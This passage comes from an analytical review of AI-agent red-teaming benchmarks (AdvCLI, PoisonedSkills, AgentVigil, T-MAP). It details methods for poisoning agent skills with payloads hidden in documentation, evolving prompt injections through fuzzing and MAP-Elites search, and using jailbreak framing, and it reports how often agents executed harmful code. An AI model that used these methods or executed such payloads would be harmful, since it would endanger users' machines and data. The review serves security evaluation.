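AdvCLI has two measures. The bypass success rate is the share of tasks on which the agent used at least one tool that interacts with the machine after receiving the malicious request. The attack success rate is the share on which the check confirmed that the agent achieved the goal. The bypass success rate is best read as the share of tasks on which the agent began to act, because it counts an agent that lists the files in a folder and then declines to go further, but not one that writes out a full attack plan without using a tool. Other studies define success differently.

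In the revised version, agents achieved the goal in an average of 46.14% of technique-based tasks and 18.68% of chains, but results varied widely. The table shows selected first-attempt results, giving the share of tasks on which the agent began to act and then the share on which it achieved the goal. The rows for DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM come from the revision and the others from the original study. ReAct and AutoGPT are open frameworks that can run different models, while Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI are commercial coding agents.

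| Agent and model | Direct requests (acted / achieved) | Technique-based tasks (acted / achieved) | Chains (acted / achieved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 72.5% / 35.0% | 91.9% / 51.4% | 61.5% / 23.1% |
| ReAct, GPT-4.1 | 82.5% / 37.5% | 95.9% / 67.6% | 88.5% / 23.1% |
| ReAct, Llama 4 Maverick | 95.0% / 37.5% | 97.3% / 54.1% | 88.5% / 15.4% |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% / 20.0% | 54.1% / 37.8% | 0% / 0% |
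| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 30.0% / 15.0% | 81.1% / 54.1% | 38.5% / 15.4% |
| AutoGPT, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.0% / 15.0% | 52.7% / 28.4% | 7.7% / 3.8% |
| AutoGPT, Kimi K2.6 | 10.0% / 0% | 37.8% / 17.6% | 3.8% / 0% |
| AutoGPT, GLM 5.1 | 15.0% / 5.0% | 40.5% / 28.4% | 11.5% / 0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.0% / 5.0% | 56.8% / 39.2% | 7.7% / 3.8% |
| Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.1 | 27.5% / 15.0% | 86.5% / 62.2% | 53.8% / 23.1% |

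Results depend on the agent framework as well as the model. GPT-4o began 72.5% of the direct requests under ReAct but only 30% under AutoGPT, which adds a step where the model reflects on its work. On 16 technique-based tasks where an agent typically succeeded only on its last attempt, 80% of the failures under AutoGPT involved a detailed plan that the agent never carried out. Under ReAct, the most common cause of failure, at 57.5%, was output being cut off while the agent was still debugging a long program. Neither kind of failure is a refusal, and better software could turn some of them into successes without any change to the model.

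GPT-4o under ReAct achieved 83.8% of the technique-based goals with up to five tries, compared with 51.4% on the first try. Attackers can usually try again, so first-attempt figures understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

The revised version also breaks down the technique-based results by tactic. GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's agent software, achieved 63.6% of the Credential Access goals but only 8% of the Persistence goals. Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code, achieved 18.2% and 16%. These categories are small. The percentages are consistent with 11 Credential Access tasks and 25 Persistence tasks. The rates for Initial Access and Lateral Movement are always 0% or 100%, as they would be with one task each, so Claude Opus 4.7's 100% for Initial Access is probably a single success.

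### Does attacker knowledge explain the difference?

Almost every agent did better on technique-based tasks than on direct requests. The only exception among the 15 comparisons in the original study was Gemini 2.5 Flash under AutoGPT, which scored 10.8% on technique-based tasks and 15% on direct requests on the first attempt. The developers present the difference as evidence that a user who knows how real attackers work can get more harm out of an agent. That may be true, but the difference cannot establish it because the two sets contain different tasks.

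The deletion example has a close counterpart among the direct requests, so it is a useful test of how well the two sets match. Both tasks aim to delete the same system directory. The direct request asks the agent to delete it immediately on the workstation, while the technique-based request asks the agent to write a program on the administration server that will delete it later. The technique-based request contains more attacker knowledge, but it is also longer and differs in the machine and type of task. Any of these differences could change the result. This pair shares a goal, but a comparison of 40 tasks with 74 cannot match every goal.

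Comparing the two success measures partly explains the difference between direct requests and technique-based tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 in Cursor CLI began only 27.5% of direct requests but 86.5% of technique-based tasks. Of those it began, it completed 55% and 72% respectively, so most of the difference comes from its willingness to start. Llama 4 Maverick under ReAct began nearly everything in both sets, so refusals can't explain its difference. It achieved 39% of the direct goals it began and 56% of the technique-based ones. The technique-based tasks were easier for this model to finish, perhaps because the request supplied a method or because the goals themselves were easier.

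Even where willingness is the cause, it may depend little on knowledge. A request to configure a listening program sounds more like system administration than a request to delete a system directory does. This explanation is plausible because Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that replacing a stated intent with a neutral question on the same subject raised compliance by 9 to 31 percentage points. ATT&CK is public, and a large model has probably seen much of it in training. Including a technique in the prompt may therefore do less to teach the model how to attack than to specify which of several familiar methods the user wants.

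AdvCLI has a better-controlled comparison of its own. Its revision also presents the technique-based tasks as part of a capture-the-flag exercise, a type of legal hacking competition, changing only the framing. Averaged over all tactics and agents, the attack success rate rose from 32.65% to 42.33%. That average gives each tactic equal weight, whether it has one task or dozens, but the rate also rose in the larger categories, by 13 percentage points for Persistence and 11 for Defense Evasion. For Claude Opus 4.7, the Persistence rate rose from 16% to 48%.

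Jailbreak framing does not always help the attacker. In the original study, adding a jailbreak to the multi-stage chains raised GPT-4.1's success under ReAct from 50% to about 96% over five attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at zero. On the technique-based tasks, the jailbreak reduced Claude Sonnet 4's five-attempt rate from 41.9% to zero. The developers think it made the malicious purpose easier to recognize. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the jailbreak percentages for these tasks fit a set of 80, not 74, so the two runs may not have used the same tasks.

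The developers also tested two filters that screen requests before they reach the agent. Llama Guard 4 let through 28.75% of technique-based requests, and OpenAI's moderation service let through 83.75%. The developers didn't run the filters on direct requests, so these results don't show whether technique-based wording disguises harm. If it does, direct requests should get through less often.

In a fair test, evaluators would write each goal at least twice, with and without the technique, and keep the machine, starting permissions and success check the same. A third version could match the technique-based one in length and technical tone without giving a method. If only the version with the method succeeded more often than the version without the technique, attacker knowledge would be a good explanation. If both long versions did, the wording would be the more likely cause.

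### Multi-stage chains

Single-technique tasks leave out much of what makes an intrusion dangerous. Attackers usually want administrator permissions so they can do something else, and a test that stops once the agent has them does not show whether it could use them. AdvCLI's chains join such steps. In one, the agent must find a flaw that gives it full permissions on a server, then use them to recover every user's password. In another, it gains higher permissions and then sets up a hidden program that keeps copying users' files to a second machine.

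The average success rate on chains is less than half that on technique-based tasks, but we would expect a similar drop just from requiring several steps. If an agent had a 46.14% chance of completing each step, and the steps were independent, it would complete two in a row 21% of the time and three 10% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, since an agent that agrees to the first will often agree to the rest, and one that can't get administrator permissions never reaches the second. Still, the calculation shows that a low rate on chains doesn't mean agents find them more objectionable.

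Claude Sonnet 4 under ReAct began 54.1% of technique-based tasks but none of the 26 chains. GPT-4.1 began 88.5% of the chains and completed 23.1% on its first attempt. Both had low completion rates, but Claude declined to start the chains, while GPT-4.1 tried and mostly failed. A developer would worry much more about GPT-4.1, because a more capable model or a few more attempts could turn those failures into completed attacks. Five attempts raised its completion rate to 50%.

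Like many real attacks, chains also span several of ATT&CK's categories. If a chain that runs from Privilege Escalation through Credential Access to Exfiltration succeeds, a tester can reasonably count a success in each. If it fails, a single check at the end does not show which step failed, so the tester cannot assign the failure to a category. A check after each step would show, for example, that an agent had gained administrator permissions even if it never found the passwords. Adding these checks would mean more work on tests that already take the most effort to build.

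### The cost of writing by hand

CyberSecEval has about seven times as many ATT&CK prompts as AdvCLI has tasks, but many of its prompts share a behaviour, so the ratio overstates its advantage in variety. Its prompts do take much less work to produce. An engineer can add a fragment in minutes and get dozens of new prompts from it. For AdvCLI, an expert has to decide whether a technique works on the test system, prepare the machines, write the task, build a check and confirm that everything works after a reset. A new operating system may require repeating much of that work. AdvCLI's 77 techniques all work on a single version of Linux, which rules out Windows-only entries such as Scheduled Task.

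Small sets also give imprecise results. An agent that completes 6 of 26 chains has a success rate of 23%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11% to 42%. Two agents would have to differ greatly for a tester to be sure that one was safer. Expert judgement also has limits. AdvCLI's three experts all came from the same institution, and they could only write attacks that occurred to them.

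Hand-written tasks are still worth the effort for testing agents, because prompts alone, even a thousand of them, cannot show that an agent changed anything on a machine. Most of the effort goes into the goal, the environment and the check, which can stay the same when the wording changes. An expert could write a few dozen goals with reliable checks, and a program could then vary the role the user claims, the amount of technical detail and the apparent purpose. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's pairs and AdvCLI's capture-the-flag runs already do this on a small scale, with two versions of each case. A language model can produce many more versions, as long as the same check still applies to the result each one requests.

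## Multiplying seeds into variants: the PoisonedSkills pipeline

PoisonedSkills, a framework published in April 2026, tests how coding agents handle poisoned skills. Experts wrote 81 skills by hand, and a language model expanded them to 1,070. The evaluation ran every skill on eight combinations of agent and model. Unlike in AdvCLI's tasks, the user is innocent and asks for a routine job, and the harm comes from the skill the agent uses to do it.

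Skills often contain worked examples and configuration templates, which agents tend to copy because they treat the skill as an authority on the task. The attack, called Document-Driven Implicit Payload Execution (DDIPE), puts the payload in this material without explicitly telling the agent to execute it. All 1,070 cases use this delivery method, but the payload and the presentation vary.

### From 150 incidents to 15 categories

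The researchers reviewed over 150 cases from 2021 to 2026 in which attackers had poisoned software that other people relied on, using GitHub's advisory database, the US National Vulnerability Database and OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. They extracted the ways attackers had manipulated code, grouped them into categories and only then matched the categories to ATT&CK. Fourteen of the 15 categories have technique identifiers, and the last is a catch-all for attacks that combine several stages.

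| Tactic assigned by the researchers | Categories and identifiers |
|---|---|
| Execution | Remote command execution (T1059.004), codebase injection (T1059) |
| Persistence | Persistence implant (T1053, T1543), SSH backdoor (T1098.004) |
| Privilege Escalation | Container escape (T1611) |
| Defense Evasion | Supply-chain poisoning (T1195.002), malicious configuration (T1565.001) |
| Credential Access | Credential theft (T1552.004), environment variable theft (T1528) |
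| Exfiltration | Theft over HTTP (T1048.003), over DNS (T1048.003) and through webhooks (T1567.002) |
| Impact | Infrastructure-as-code attack (T1496), cryptomining (T1496) |
| None | Composite and other attacks |

Supply-chain poisoning here means tampering with the sources a machine gets its software packages from. Infrastructure-as-code attacks alter the files that companies use to set up servers automatically.

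Because the categories come from incidents, they reflect what attackers have done, but their level of detail is uneven. Exfiltration has three categories, one for each channel, while Discovery and Lateral Movement have none. The categories also don't match ATT&CK's entries one to one. The persistence category has two identifiers, while cryptomining and infrastructure attacks share one that fits cryptomining better.

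### The algorithm

The experts wrote five or six skills for each category. After the researchers checked them for syntax, usability and near-duplicates, 81 remained.

```
pool = the 81 seeds
for each stage, with a target of 820 skills, then 1,070:
    while the pool is below the target and attempts remain:
        draw a parent from the pool, favouring scarce categories
        pick one of this stage's mutations at random
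        have the model apply the mutation to the parent
        if the child passes validation:
            add it to the pool
    update the category weights
return the pool
```

The targets include the seeds, so Stage 1 added 739 skills and Stage 2 added 250. New skills join the pool and can become parents themselves, so some final skills may be several mutations away from anything a person wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new skills.

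The researchers choose parents by what they call inverse-coverage weighting. In its simplest form, each skill has a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of skills in its category, so a skill from a category of five is 20 times as likely to become a parent as a skill from a category of 100. Every category is equally likely to supply a parent, because the weights in each add up to 1. The published description doesn't give a formula, so the real weights may favour scarce categories more strongly than this.

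In Stage 1, the model replaces the payload and keeps the surrounding skill's structure. Stage 2 uses eight mutations in two families. Six change the setting or presentation of the attack, and two combine several harmful actions into a longer one. The average payload grew from 1,666 bytes in Stage 1 to 4,172 bytes in Stage 2.

Validation checks that the skill's main file is valid Markdown (a simple text format) with at least one block of code, that any scripts have valid syntax, and that the text is not too similar to any skill already in the pool. The researchers report that 99.1% of the output passed format validation. These checks are undemanding, since none of them runs the payload or confirms that it belongs in its category.

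### The 0.85 similarity limit

The program measures similarity with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of elements two texts share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 1 for texts with the same elements and 0 for texts that share none. The program rejects a new skill if its index with any skill in the pool is 0.85 or higher.

Suppose the elements are words, and two skills contain 100 different words each. If they share 92, then 108 words appear in at least one of them, the index is 92/108 = 0.852, and the program rejects the second skill. If they share 91, the index is 91/109 = 0.835, and the program keeps the second skill as a different test even though it shares 91% of its vocabulary with the first.

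The researchers chose a limit of 0.85 after pilot experiments in which lower limits rejected skills with different meanings and higher ones accepted near-duplicates. But no limit on shared words can reliably separate new attacks from old ones, because the payload may be a small part of the text. For example, a skill might have 200 distinct words, ten of which belong to the payload. If the model replaces those ten and keeps the rest, the index is 190/210 = 0.905, and the program discards a new attack. If the model keeps the payload and replaces 30 of the other words, the index is 170/230 = 0.739, and the program accepts an old attack with a reworded description.

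Repetition is a known problem in other synthetic collections of malicious skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) sampled 150 malicious skills from each of two large collections instead of reviewing them all, partly because many skills repeated a limited set of attack patterns. Comparing the payloads separately from the surrounding text would catch more of this repetition.

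Like CyberSecEval's prompts, variants from the same seed are not independent tests. The 1,070 skills come from 81 seeds, about 13 per seed. By the same formula, again with a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 230 independent tests. The researchers' confidence intervals treat all 1,070 as independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

### Why weighting did not balance the categories

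Supply-chain poisoning has 508 skills, or 47.5% of the total, whereas an even split would have put about 71 in each category. Environment variable theft has 11.9% and credential theft 8.6%. Cryptomining has only 0.4%, about four skills, and infrastructure-as-code attacks have 0.1%, about one. The researchers write that their weighting ensured that rare categories were represented, but a single skill is almost no evidence of how an agent handles a whole category.

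The most likely explanation is that the weight applies to the parent skill, while mutation can change the child's category. This is an inference, because the researchers don't analyse the imbalance. Stage 1 replaces one attack technique with another by design. The researchers also report that the pipeline frequently combined reading sensitive files with tampering with a package manager, which a labeller could easily count as supply-chain poisoning. If the program mutates a scarce infrastructure skill into a supply-chain skill, the infrastructure category doesn't grow, so the program can keep drawing from that category without filling it.

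If every category were equally likely to supply a parent and mutations succeeded equally often in all of them, each category would have supplied the parents of about 66 of the 989 new skills. Supply-chain poisoning gained about 500, so by this rough estimate well over 400 of its new members would have drifted from parents in other categories. Stronger weighting would raise that number further.

The timing of the weight updates may have added to the problem. The published algorithm updates the weights only when a stage ends. If the code works the same way, Stage 1 used weights based on the seeds, which were spread almost evenly, and could not respond as one category pulled ahead.

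The generator may also have refused some kinds of attack more than others. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *MalSkillBench* that safety-trained models refuse most requests for skills with malicious code and most requests for skills that manipulate an agent's reasoning. The team used a model with its refusals disabled and set the same target for each of 108 combinations of attack type, behaviour and placement. This produced 3,214 verified skills, spread roughly evenly across the combinations. The PoisonedSkills generator, Claude Opus 4.6, is safety-trained, so refusals could have reduced its output in some categories, but the published results don't include its refusal rate.

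Infrastructure attacks ended with about one skill and cryptomining with about four, although the experts wrote at least five seeds for each category. Drift and refusals can't fully explain these low counts, because the final total includes the seeds and the algorithm never removes a skill. Either the first round of checks removed most of the infrastructure seeds, or the researchers relabelled the whole collection at the end and moved some seeds to other categories.

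Recording both the parent's and the child's labels would answer the question. A pipeline could also apply its quotas to children, accepting a new skill only if that skill's own category was still below quota.

### What the eight configurations did

The researchers ran the skills on four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. They tested three models on both Claude Code and OpenHands, and one each on Codex and Gemini CLI. Each run used the same short request to process a file with the skill and had a time limit of 180 seconds.

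The bypass rate counts runs in which the agent writes harmful code or settings in its answer, whether or not it also executes them. The direct execution rate counts only those in which it does execute them. AdvCLI's "bypass success rate" is a different measure. The last column below shows the direct execution rate recalculated without the failed runs.

| Agent and model | Refused | Harmful code generated only | Executed | Failed runs | Bypass rate | Executed, all runs | Executed, valid runs |
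|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 919 | 119 | 25 | 7 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 876 | 154 | 26 | 14 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 835 | 77 | 142 | 16 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 700 | 120 | 115 | 135 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 603 | 69 | 290 | 108 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
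| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 91 | 16 | 273 | 690 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 71.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 293 | 83 | 41 | 653 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 850 | 105 | 45 | 70 | 14.0% | 4.2% | 4.5% |

All eight configurations executed some payloads, but the bypass rate overstates the immediate damage, more so for some configurations than others. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Claude Code, 83% of the bypasses were code that the agent wrote but did not run, compared with 19% for GLM-4.7 on OpenHands. Generated code can still do harm if a developer uses it later, but an operator deciding what an unattended agent may do should look at the executions first.

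The refusal counts are harder to interpret. The researchers' scheme has no separate outcome for an agent that finishes the user's job but leaves out the harmful step. Every valid run is assigned one of three other outcomes, so any such runs were probably counted as refusals. In one example of a refusal, GLM-4.7 said that it lacked permission to read the input file, noted that the skill didn't seem to do what the user asked, and asked for clarification. That response prevented harm, but there is no sign that the model recognised an attack.

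### How failed runs change the rates

MiniMax-M2.5 on OpenHands executed 273 payloads in 1,070 runs, a rate of 25.5%. But 690 of those runs failed because of timeouts, incompatible software interfaces and similar faults, which the researchers say were not security refusals. Among the 380 valid runs, the rate was 71.8%.

The choice of denominator changes which configuration looks worst. Over all runs, GLM-4.7 on OpenHands has the highest execution rate. Over valid runs, the rate for MiniMax-M2.5 on OpenHands is more than twice as high. Codex's rate is also slightly below Gemini CLI's over all runs but roughly double it over valid runs.

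The researchers describe the rates over all runs as conservative lower bounds, which is reasonable as long as readers don't use them to rank agents. The 71.8% figure is accurate only if the failed runs would have gone like the valid ones. That may not be true, since skills that make an agent do more work might cause more timeouts. If none of the 690 failed runs would have ended in execution, the true rate is 25.5%, and if all of them would have, it is 90%. The researchers' 95% confidence interval of 23.0% to 28.2% covers only sampling error, not this uncertainty. For Codex, the same calculation gives a range of 3.8% to 64.9%.

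The four main findings therefore rest on the other configurations, according to the researchers, who count five with valid results in more than 87% of runs. (Their table has six.)

### Models and agent software

Claude Code reviews an agent's actions before they happen, while OpenHands relied on the model's own training. All three models tested on both executed more payloads on OpenHands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only five "sleeper payloads", skills refused on Claude Code but executed on OpenHands, compared with 219 for GLM-4.7. The researchers conclude from Sonnet's low count that strong safety training makes Claude Code's review nearly redundant.

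The totals don't support that conclusion. Sonnet's executions rose from 25 to 115, and at most 37 of those 115 can be the 25 skills it also executed on Claude Code, the seven whose runs failed there, and the five sleepers. For the remaining skills, at least 78, Sonnet must have generated harmful code on Claude Code without running it. The sleeper count excludes them because it includes only changes from refusal to execution. The choice of agent clearly mattered for Sonnet too, though the two agents differ in several ways and the comparison can't show which feature made the difference.

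The researchers also suggest using several models as a defence, because only 17 skills (1.6%) got harmful code or execution from all three models on Claude Code. If the models failed independently, their bypass rates would predict about five such skills (1,070 × 0.135 × 0.168 × 0.205). Seventeen is more than three times that, so the models share some weaknesses. Letting any of the three models veto a skill would also combine their false alarms, which these tests couldn't measure because they included no harmless skills.

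### Results by category

The researchers give execution rates on Claude Code for seven groups of categories. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Group | Skills | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain poisoning | 508 | 2.8% (14) | 2.4% (12) | 9.4% (48) |
| Credential and environment variable theft | 219 | 2.3% (5) | 3.7% (8) | 17.8% (39) |
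| Configuration tampering | 64 | 6.3% (4) | 6.3% (4) | 20.3% (13) |
| Code and infrastructure | 124 | 1.6% (2) | 0% (0) | 13.7% (17) |
| Network exfiltration | 82 | 0% (0) | 1.2% (1) | 19.5% (16) |
| System persistence | 48 | 0% (0) | 2.1% (1) | 16.7% (8) |
| Other | 25 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 4.0% (1) |

Supply-chain poisoning accounts for 14 of Sonnet's 25 executions, mainly because there are so many supply-chain skills. Its rate is less than half that of configuration tampering, but that difference is uncertain because configuration tampering's four executions out of 64 are consistent with a true rate from about 2.5% to 15%. Sonnet executed none of the 48 persistence skills, but the true rate could still be as high as 7%, or higher given that many skills share a seed.

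Supply-chain poisoning and configuration tampering produced 18 of Sonnet's 25 executions, which the researchers take as evidence that bypasses happen mainly because the attacks resemble routine developer work. But these two groups also contain 53% of all the skills. Sonnet executed 3.1% of the skills in these groups and 1.4% of the rest, which is consistent with the researchers' explanation, although the numbers are small. For MiniMax-M2.5 the pattern is reversed, with 10.7% against 16.3%, so the explanation may hold for Sonnet but not for all three models.

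The uneven mix also affects the overall execution rates. Supply-chain skills make up nearly half the collection, and MiniMax-M2.5 was less likely to execute them than any other kind except the small "other" group. Without them, its execution rate on Claude Code would be 16.7% instead of 13.3%.

Because the categories are grouped, there is no separate rate for the scarcest ones, cryptomining and infrastructure attacks, though a rate based on four skills or one would mean very little.

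The researchers also report that the skills Sonnet executed averaged 1,850 bytes, while those it refused averaged 2,214. They suggest that longer payloads give a model more signs of an attack. The medians are only 4% apart, at 1,886 and 1,964 bytes, so a few long refused skills may account for much of the difference in averages. The effect of length is also hard to isolate because Stage 2 skills are both longer and more elaborate.

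### How the researchers classified the runs

Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the judge model. It read each request and the full record of what the agent did, and classified the outcome. Two security experts then reviewed a random 10% sample without seeing its answers. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

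If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 means the judge and the experts agreed on about 95% of cases.

This is a good result, but it doesn't rule out systematic bias, contrary to the researchers' claim. Most runs ended in refusal, so a judge could do well overall and still make mistakes on the rare executions. A 10% sample would contain only two or three of Sonnet's 25 executions on Claude Code. Sonnet was also judging its own behaviour in two of the eight configurations.

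The execution counts are based on more than the judge's verdicts. The researchers also checked records of system activity and reproduced every executed case in an isolated container. When the judge marked a run as generated or executed, they repeated it at least three times and kept the result only if most of the repeats confirmed it. They describe no repeats for refusals, so a skill that works only occasionally could be counted as safe after a single refusal. The paper also gives the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, as 0 in one place and 0.3 in another, so it is unclear how much the models' answers could vary between runs.

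### One weak baseline and other limits

To show that hiding the payload in documentation matters, the researchers compared it with plain orders to perform the harmful action. Sonnet on Claude Code executed none (0%) of the 1,070 plain orders and 25 (2.3%) of the documentation payloads. In the abstract, the researchers report the 0% next to bypass rates of 11.6% to 33.5%, which makes the advantage look much larger. Those rates come from all eight configurations and include code that no agent ran.

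The researchers acknowledge that this was their only baseline and that a stronger one, such as the Skill-Inject benchmark, which also puts malicious instructions in skill files, might narrow the gap. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports attack success rates for Skill-Inject ranging from 7–17% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 57–83% on Google's Gemini models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2.3% because the models and tasks differ, but they show that instructions in a skill can succeed far more often than the plain orders did.

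They also didn't test their disguise techniques separately, so the results can't show which of them matter. They didn't include Llama models or the coding tool Cursor either. Because a Claude model wrote the variants, they considered whether the skills might be tuned to Claude. They pointed out that, on Claude Code, Sonnet had a lower bypass rate than the two models from other companies. That shows that the skills work on other models, but not whether Sonnet would have done better or worse against variants from a different generator.

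The only separate defence the researchers tested was SkillScan, a scanner that inspects a skill before an agent uses it. It caught 90.7% of the skills and missed 99, 27 of which also got past a model. The researchers reported four vulnerabilities to the companies and projects behind the agents. All four were confirmed, and two led to fixes. OpenHands added a warning to its standard instructions that content from a repository is untrusted, and the three attacks that had succeeded in that case then ended in refusal. Three attacks are too few to tell how well the warning works in general.

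Every execution rate in the study also assumes that the agent has already loaded the poisoned skill. The researchers say the risk may be lower in practice, where an agent may have hundreds of skills to choose from for the same job. Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this selection step in *MetaCascade*, using skills made by the DDIPE method. They gave two agents the five best matches from collections of roughly 18,000 to 30,000 skills. Without defences, the agents selected the poisoned skill in 25% to 29% of tasks. With defences that rerank or scan skills, the average fell below 7%.

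If an agent selected such a skill 27% of the time and then executed its payload at Sonnet's OpenHands rate of 10.7%, about 2.9% of tasks would end in harm. This estimate is only illustrative because the two rates come from different agents and models. Attackers can also raise the selection rate by optimising the descriptions that agents use to choose a skill. When Wen and colleagues did this, the agents picked the poisoned skill in 74% of tasks.

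## Mutation guided by the target's responses

PoisonedSkills generated all 1,070 skills before testing them on agents, so the results could not guide generation. A program that tests each new variant on the agent immediately can use the result to choose what to mutate next. This tends to find more successful attacks in the same number of attempts, but each agent then faces a different set of attacks.

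### The fuzzing loop

The idea comes from fuzzing, a way of testing ordinary software by feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. The tester doesn't need to see the program's internals. A fuzzer that learns from its results repeats five steps:

1. Select a case from the pool.
2. Mutate it.
3. Run the variant on the target.
4. Score what happened.
5. Keep the variant as a possible parent if it scored well enough.

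GPTFuzzer applied this loop to language models in 2023, starting from human-written jailbreak templates. It attacked chat models with single messages and assumed that the attacker controlled the whole message. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls only part of what the agent reads, and the agent may take many steps before it reaches the planted text.

The attacker may also learn very little from each attempt. Someone who plants a malicious email can perhaps check whether the agent sent the stolen data, but can't see how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. If the first hundred variants all fail, the program has no basis for choosing which one to mutate next.

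### AgentVigil

In *AGENTVIGIL*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) adapted the loop to indirect prompt injection. They collected attack templates from published research, websites and their own ideas. The templates have blanks for the model's name, the user's task and the attacker's goal, so one template fits many tasks. The program can therefore score a template by the share of tasks on which it works, which is more informative than a single success or failure.

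GPT-4o-mini, a small model, produces the variants. It can shorten a template, expand it, rephrase it, combine it with another, or write a new one in a similar style. The program picks one of these five operations at random.

A variant's score is its success rate plus a bonus for succeeding on tasks where every earlier template had failed. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, one variant succeeds on four where earlier templates had also succeeded, and another succeeds on three where they had all failed. The second variant scores higher if the bonus is large enough.

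To select the next parent, AgentVigil keeps a family tree of templates and uses a rule called UCB1, which favours templates that have scored well or that the program has seldom tried. In its usual form, the rule picks the template with the highest value of

score + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the total number of visits, n is the number of visits to that template, and c sets how much the program values exploring. Suppose c = 1, template A has a score of 0.6 after 20 visits, and template B has a score of 0.4 after two. A's value is 0.99 and B's is 1.64, so the program tries B. If B still scores 0.4 after ten visits, its value drops to 0.98 while A's is 1.01, and the program goes back to A. A visit to a variant also counts as a visit to its ancestors, so a whole family loses priority once the program has explored it thoroughly.

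Wang and colleagues ran the search against o3-mini on 142 tasks from AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks that PIAtlas later examined. AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of these tasks, the starting templates on 63%, and the templates after ten rounds of search on 71%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the starting templates, and the search added 8 percentage points. On VWA-adv, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, the starting templates raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 36% to 54%. The paper reports the rate after the search as 70% in its text but 60% in its tables, so the search added either 16 points or 6.

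Progress was much slower when Wang and colleagues replaced their search strategy with random selection of parents. When they kept the strategy but started from AgentDojo's handwritten attacks, progress stopped after about four rounds.

They then tried the five highest-scoring templates from each search on new tasks and other models, counting a task as a success if any of the five worked.

| Model | AgentDojo: handwritten / AgentVigil | VWA-adv: handwritten / AgentVigil |
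|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% / 65% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 25% / 19% | 44% / 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% / 43% | 29% / 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% / 4% | 51% / 42% |
| Gemini 2 Flash (experimental) | not tested | 50% / 67% |

The templates worked well on new tasks for the model they had evolved against, but less reliably on other models. They did worse than the handwritten attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because Claude was more vulnerable to simpler prompts. A developer who tested Claude only with these templates would have underestimated how easily it could be attacked.

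Defences changed the results in a similar way. Repeating the user's instructions after each tool call cut AgentVigil's success rate on o3-mini from 71% to 12%, below the 21% for the handwritten attacks. But Wang and colleagues had evolved the templates without that defence, and a search run against the defended agent might have found a way round it.

### Keeping the best case in each cell

AgentVigil's bonus encourages variety but doesn't guarantee it. The MAP-Elites algorithm (Mouret and Clune, 2015) divides the pool into cells and keeps the best case in each. A new case competes only with the case already in its cell.

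Suppose a tester wants to cover two kinds of harm and two styles of persuasion, and scores each case from 0 (the agent refused) to 3 (the agent completed the harmful action). The search starts with four cases.

| | Role play | Claim of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak | A, level 2 | B, level 0 |
| Property loss | C, level 0 | D, level 1 |

In each round, the program takes a parent from one cell and writes a new case for a target cell, which may be the same cell.

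| Round | Parent | Target cell | New case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Data leak, authority | E, level 3 | E replaces B |
| 2 | E | Property loss, role play | F, level 1 | F replaces C |
| 3 | E | Data leak, role play | G, level 2 | G ties with A, and the judge prefers A |
| 4 | A | Data leak, authority | H, level 2 | E stays |

The archive now holds A, E, F and D, one for each cell. Keeping only the four highest-scoring cases would have left E, A, G and H, which are all data leaks. Every later parent would then have been a data leak too, and property loss might have dropped out of the search. The archive keeps F and D despite their low scores, so later mutations can improve on them.

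This preserves variety between cells but not within them. The archive discards case G because it shares a cell with case A, even though G might have led the agent to use quite different tools.

### T-MAP and the agent's tool calls

*T-MAP* (March 2026), by researchers at KAIST, UCLA and the company DeepAuto.ai, uses an archive of this kind to attack agents. The archive has 64 cells, with eight kinds of harm as rows and eight attack styles as columns. In the password example's terms, the rows roughly describe the payload and the columns describe the construction. The archive has no axis for delivery because the user sends every prompt directly.

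The search also uses the record of the agent's tool calls, which can show failures that its written reply might not. For example, an agent may agree to a harmful request and then fail because it calls a tool with the wrong settings. T-MAP picks a parent from the cells where the agent did not simply refuse, and picks the target cell at random from all 64. A model reads the records of both cells' current cases and notes what helped the parent and what held back the target. T-MAP also keeps a graph that shows how often each step from one tool to the next worked and why it failed. The model that writes the new prompt receives the notes and the graph.

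The researchers tested GPT-5-mini in five environments, where it could run code, use Slack or Gmail, control a browser, or manage files. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the attacks and judged the results. Each method had 300 attempts per environment, except the first one in the table, which wrote one prompt per cell. The researchers then scored the best prompt in each cell.

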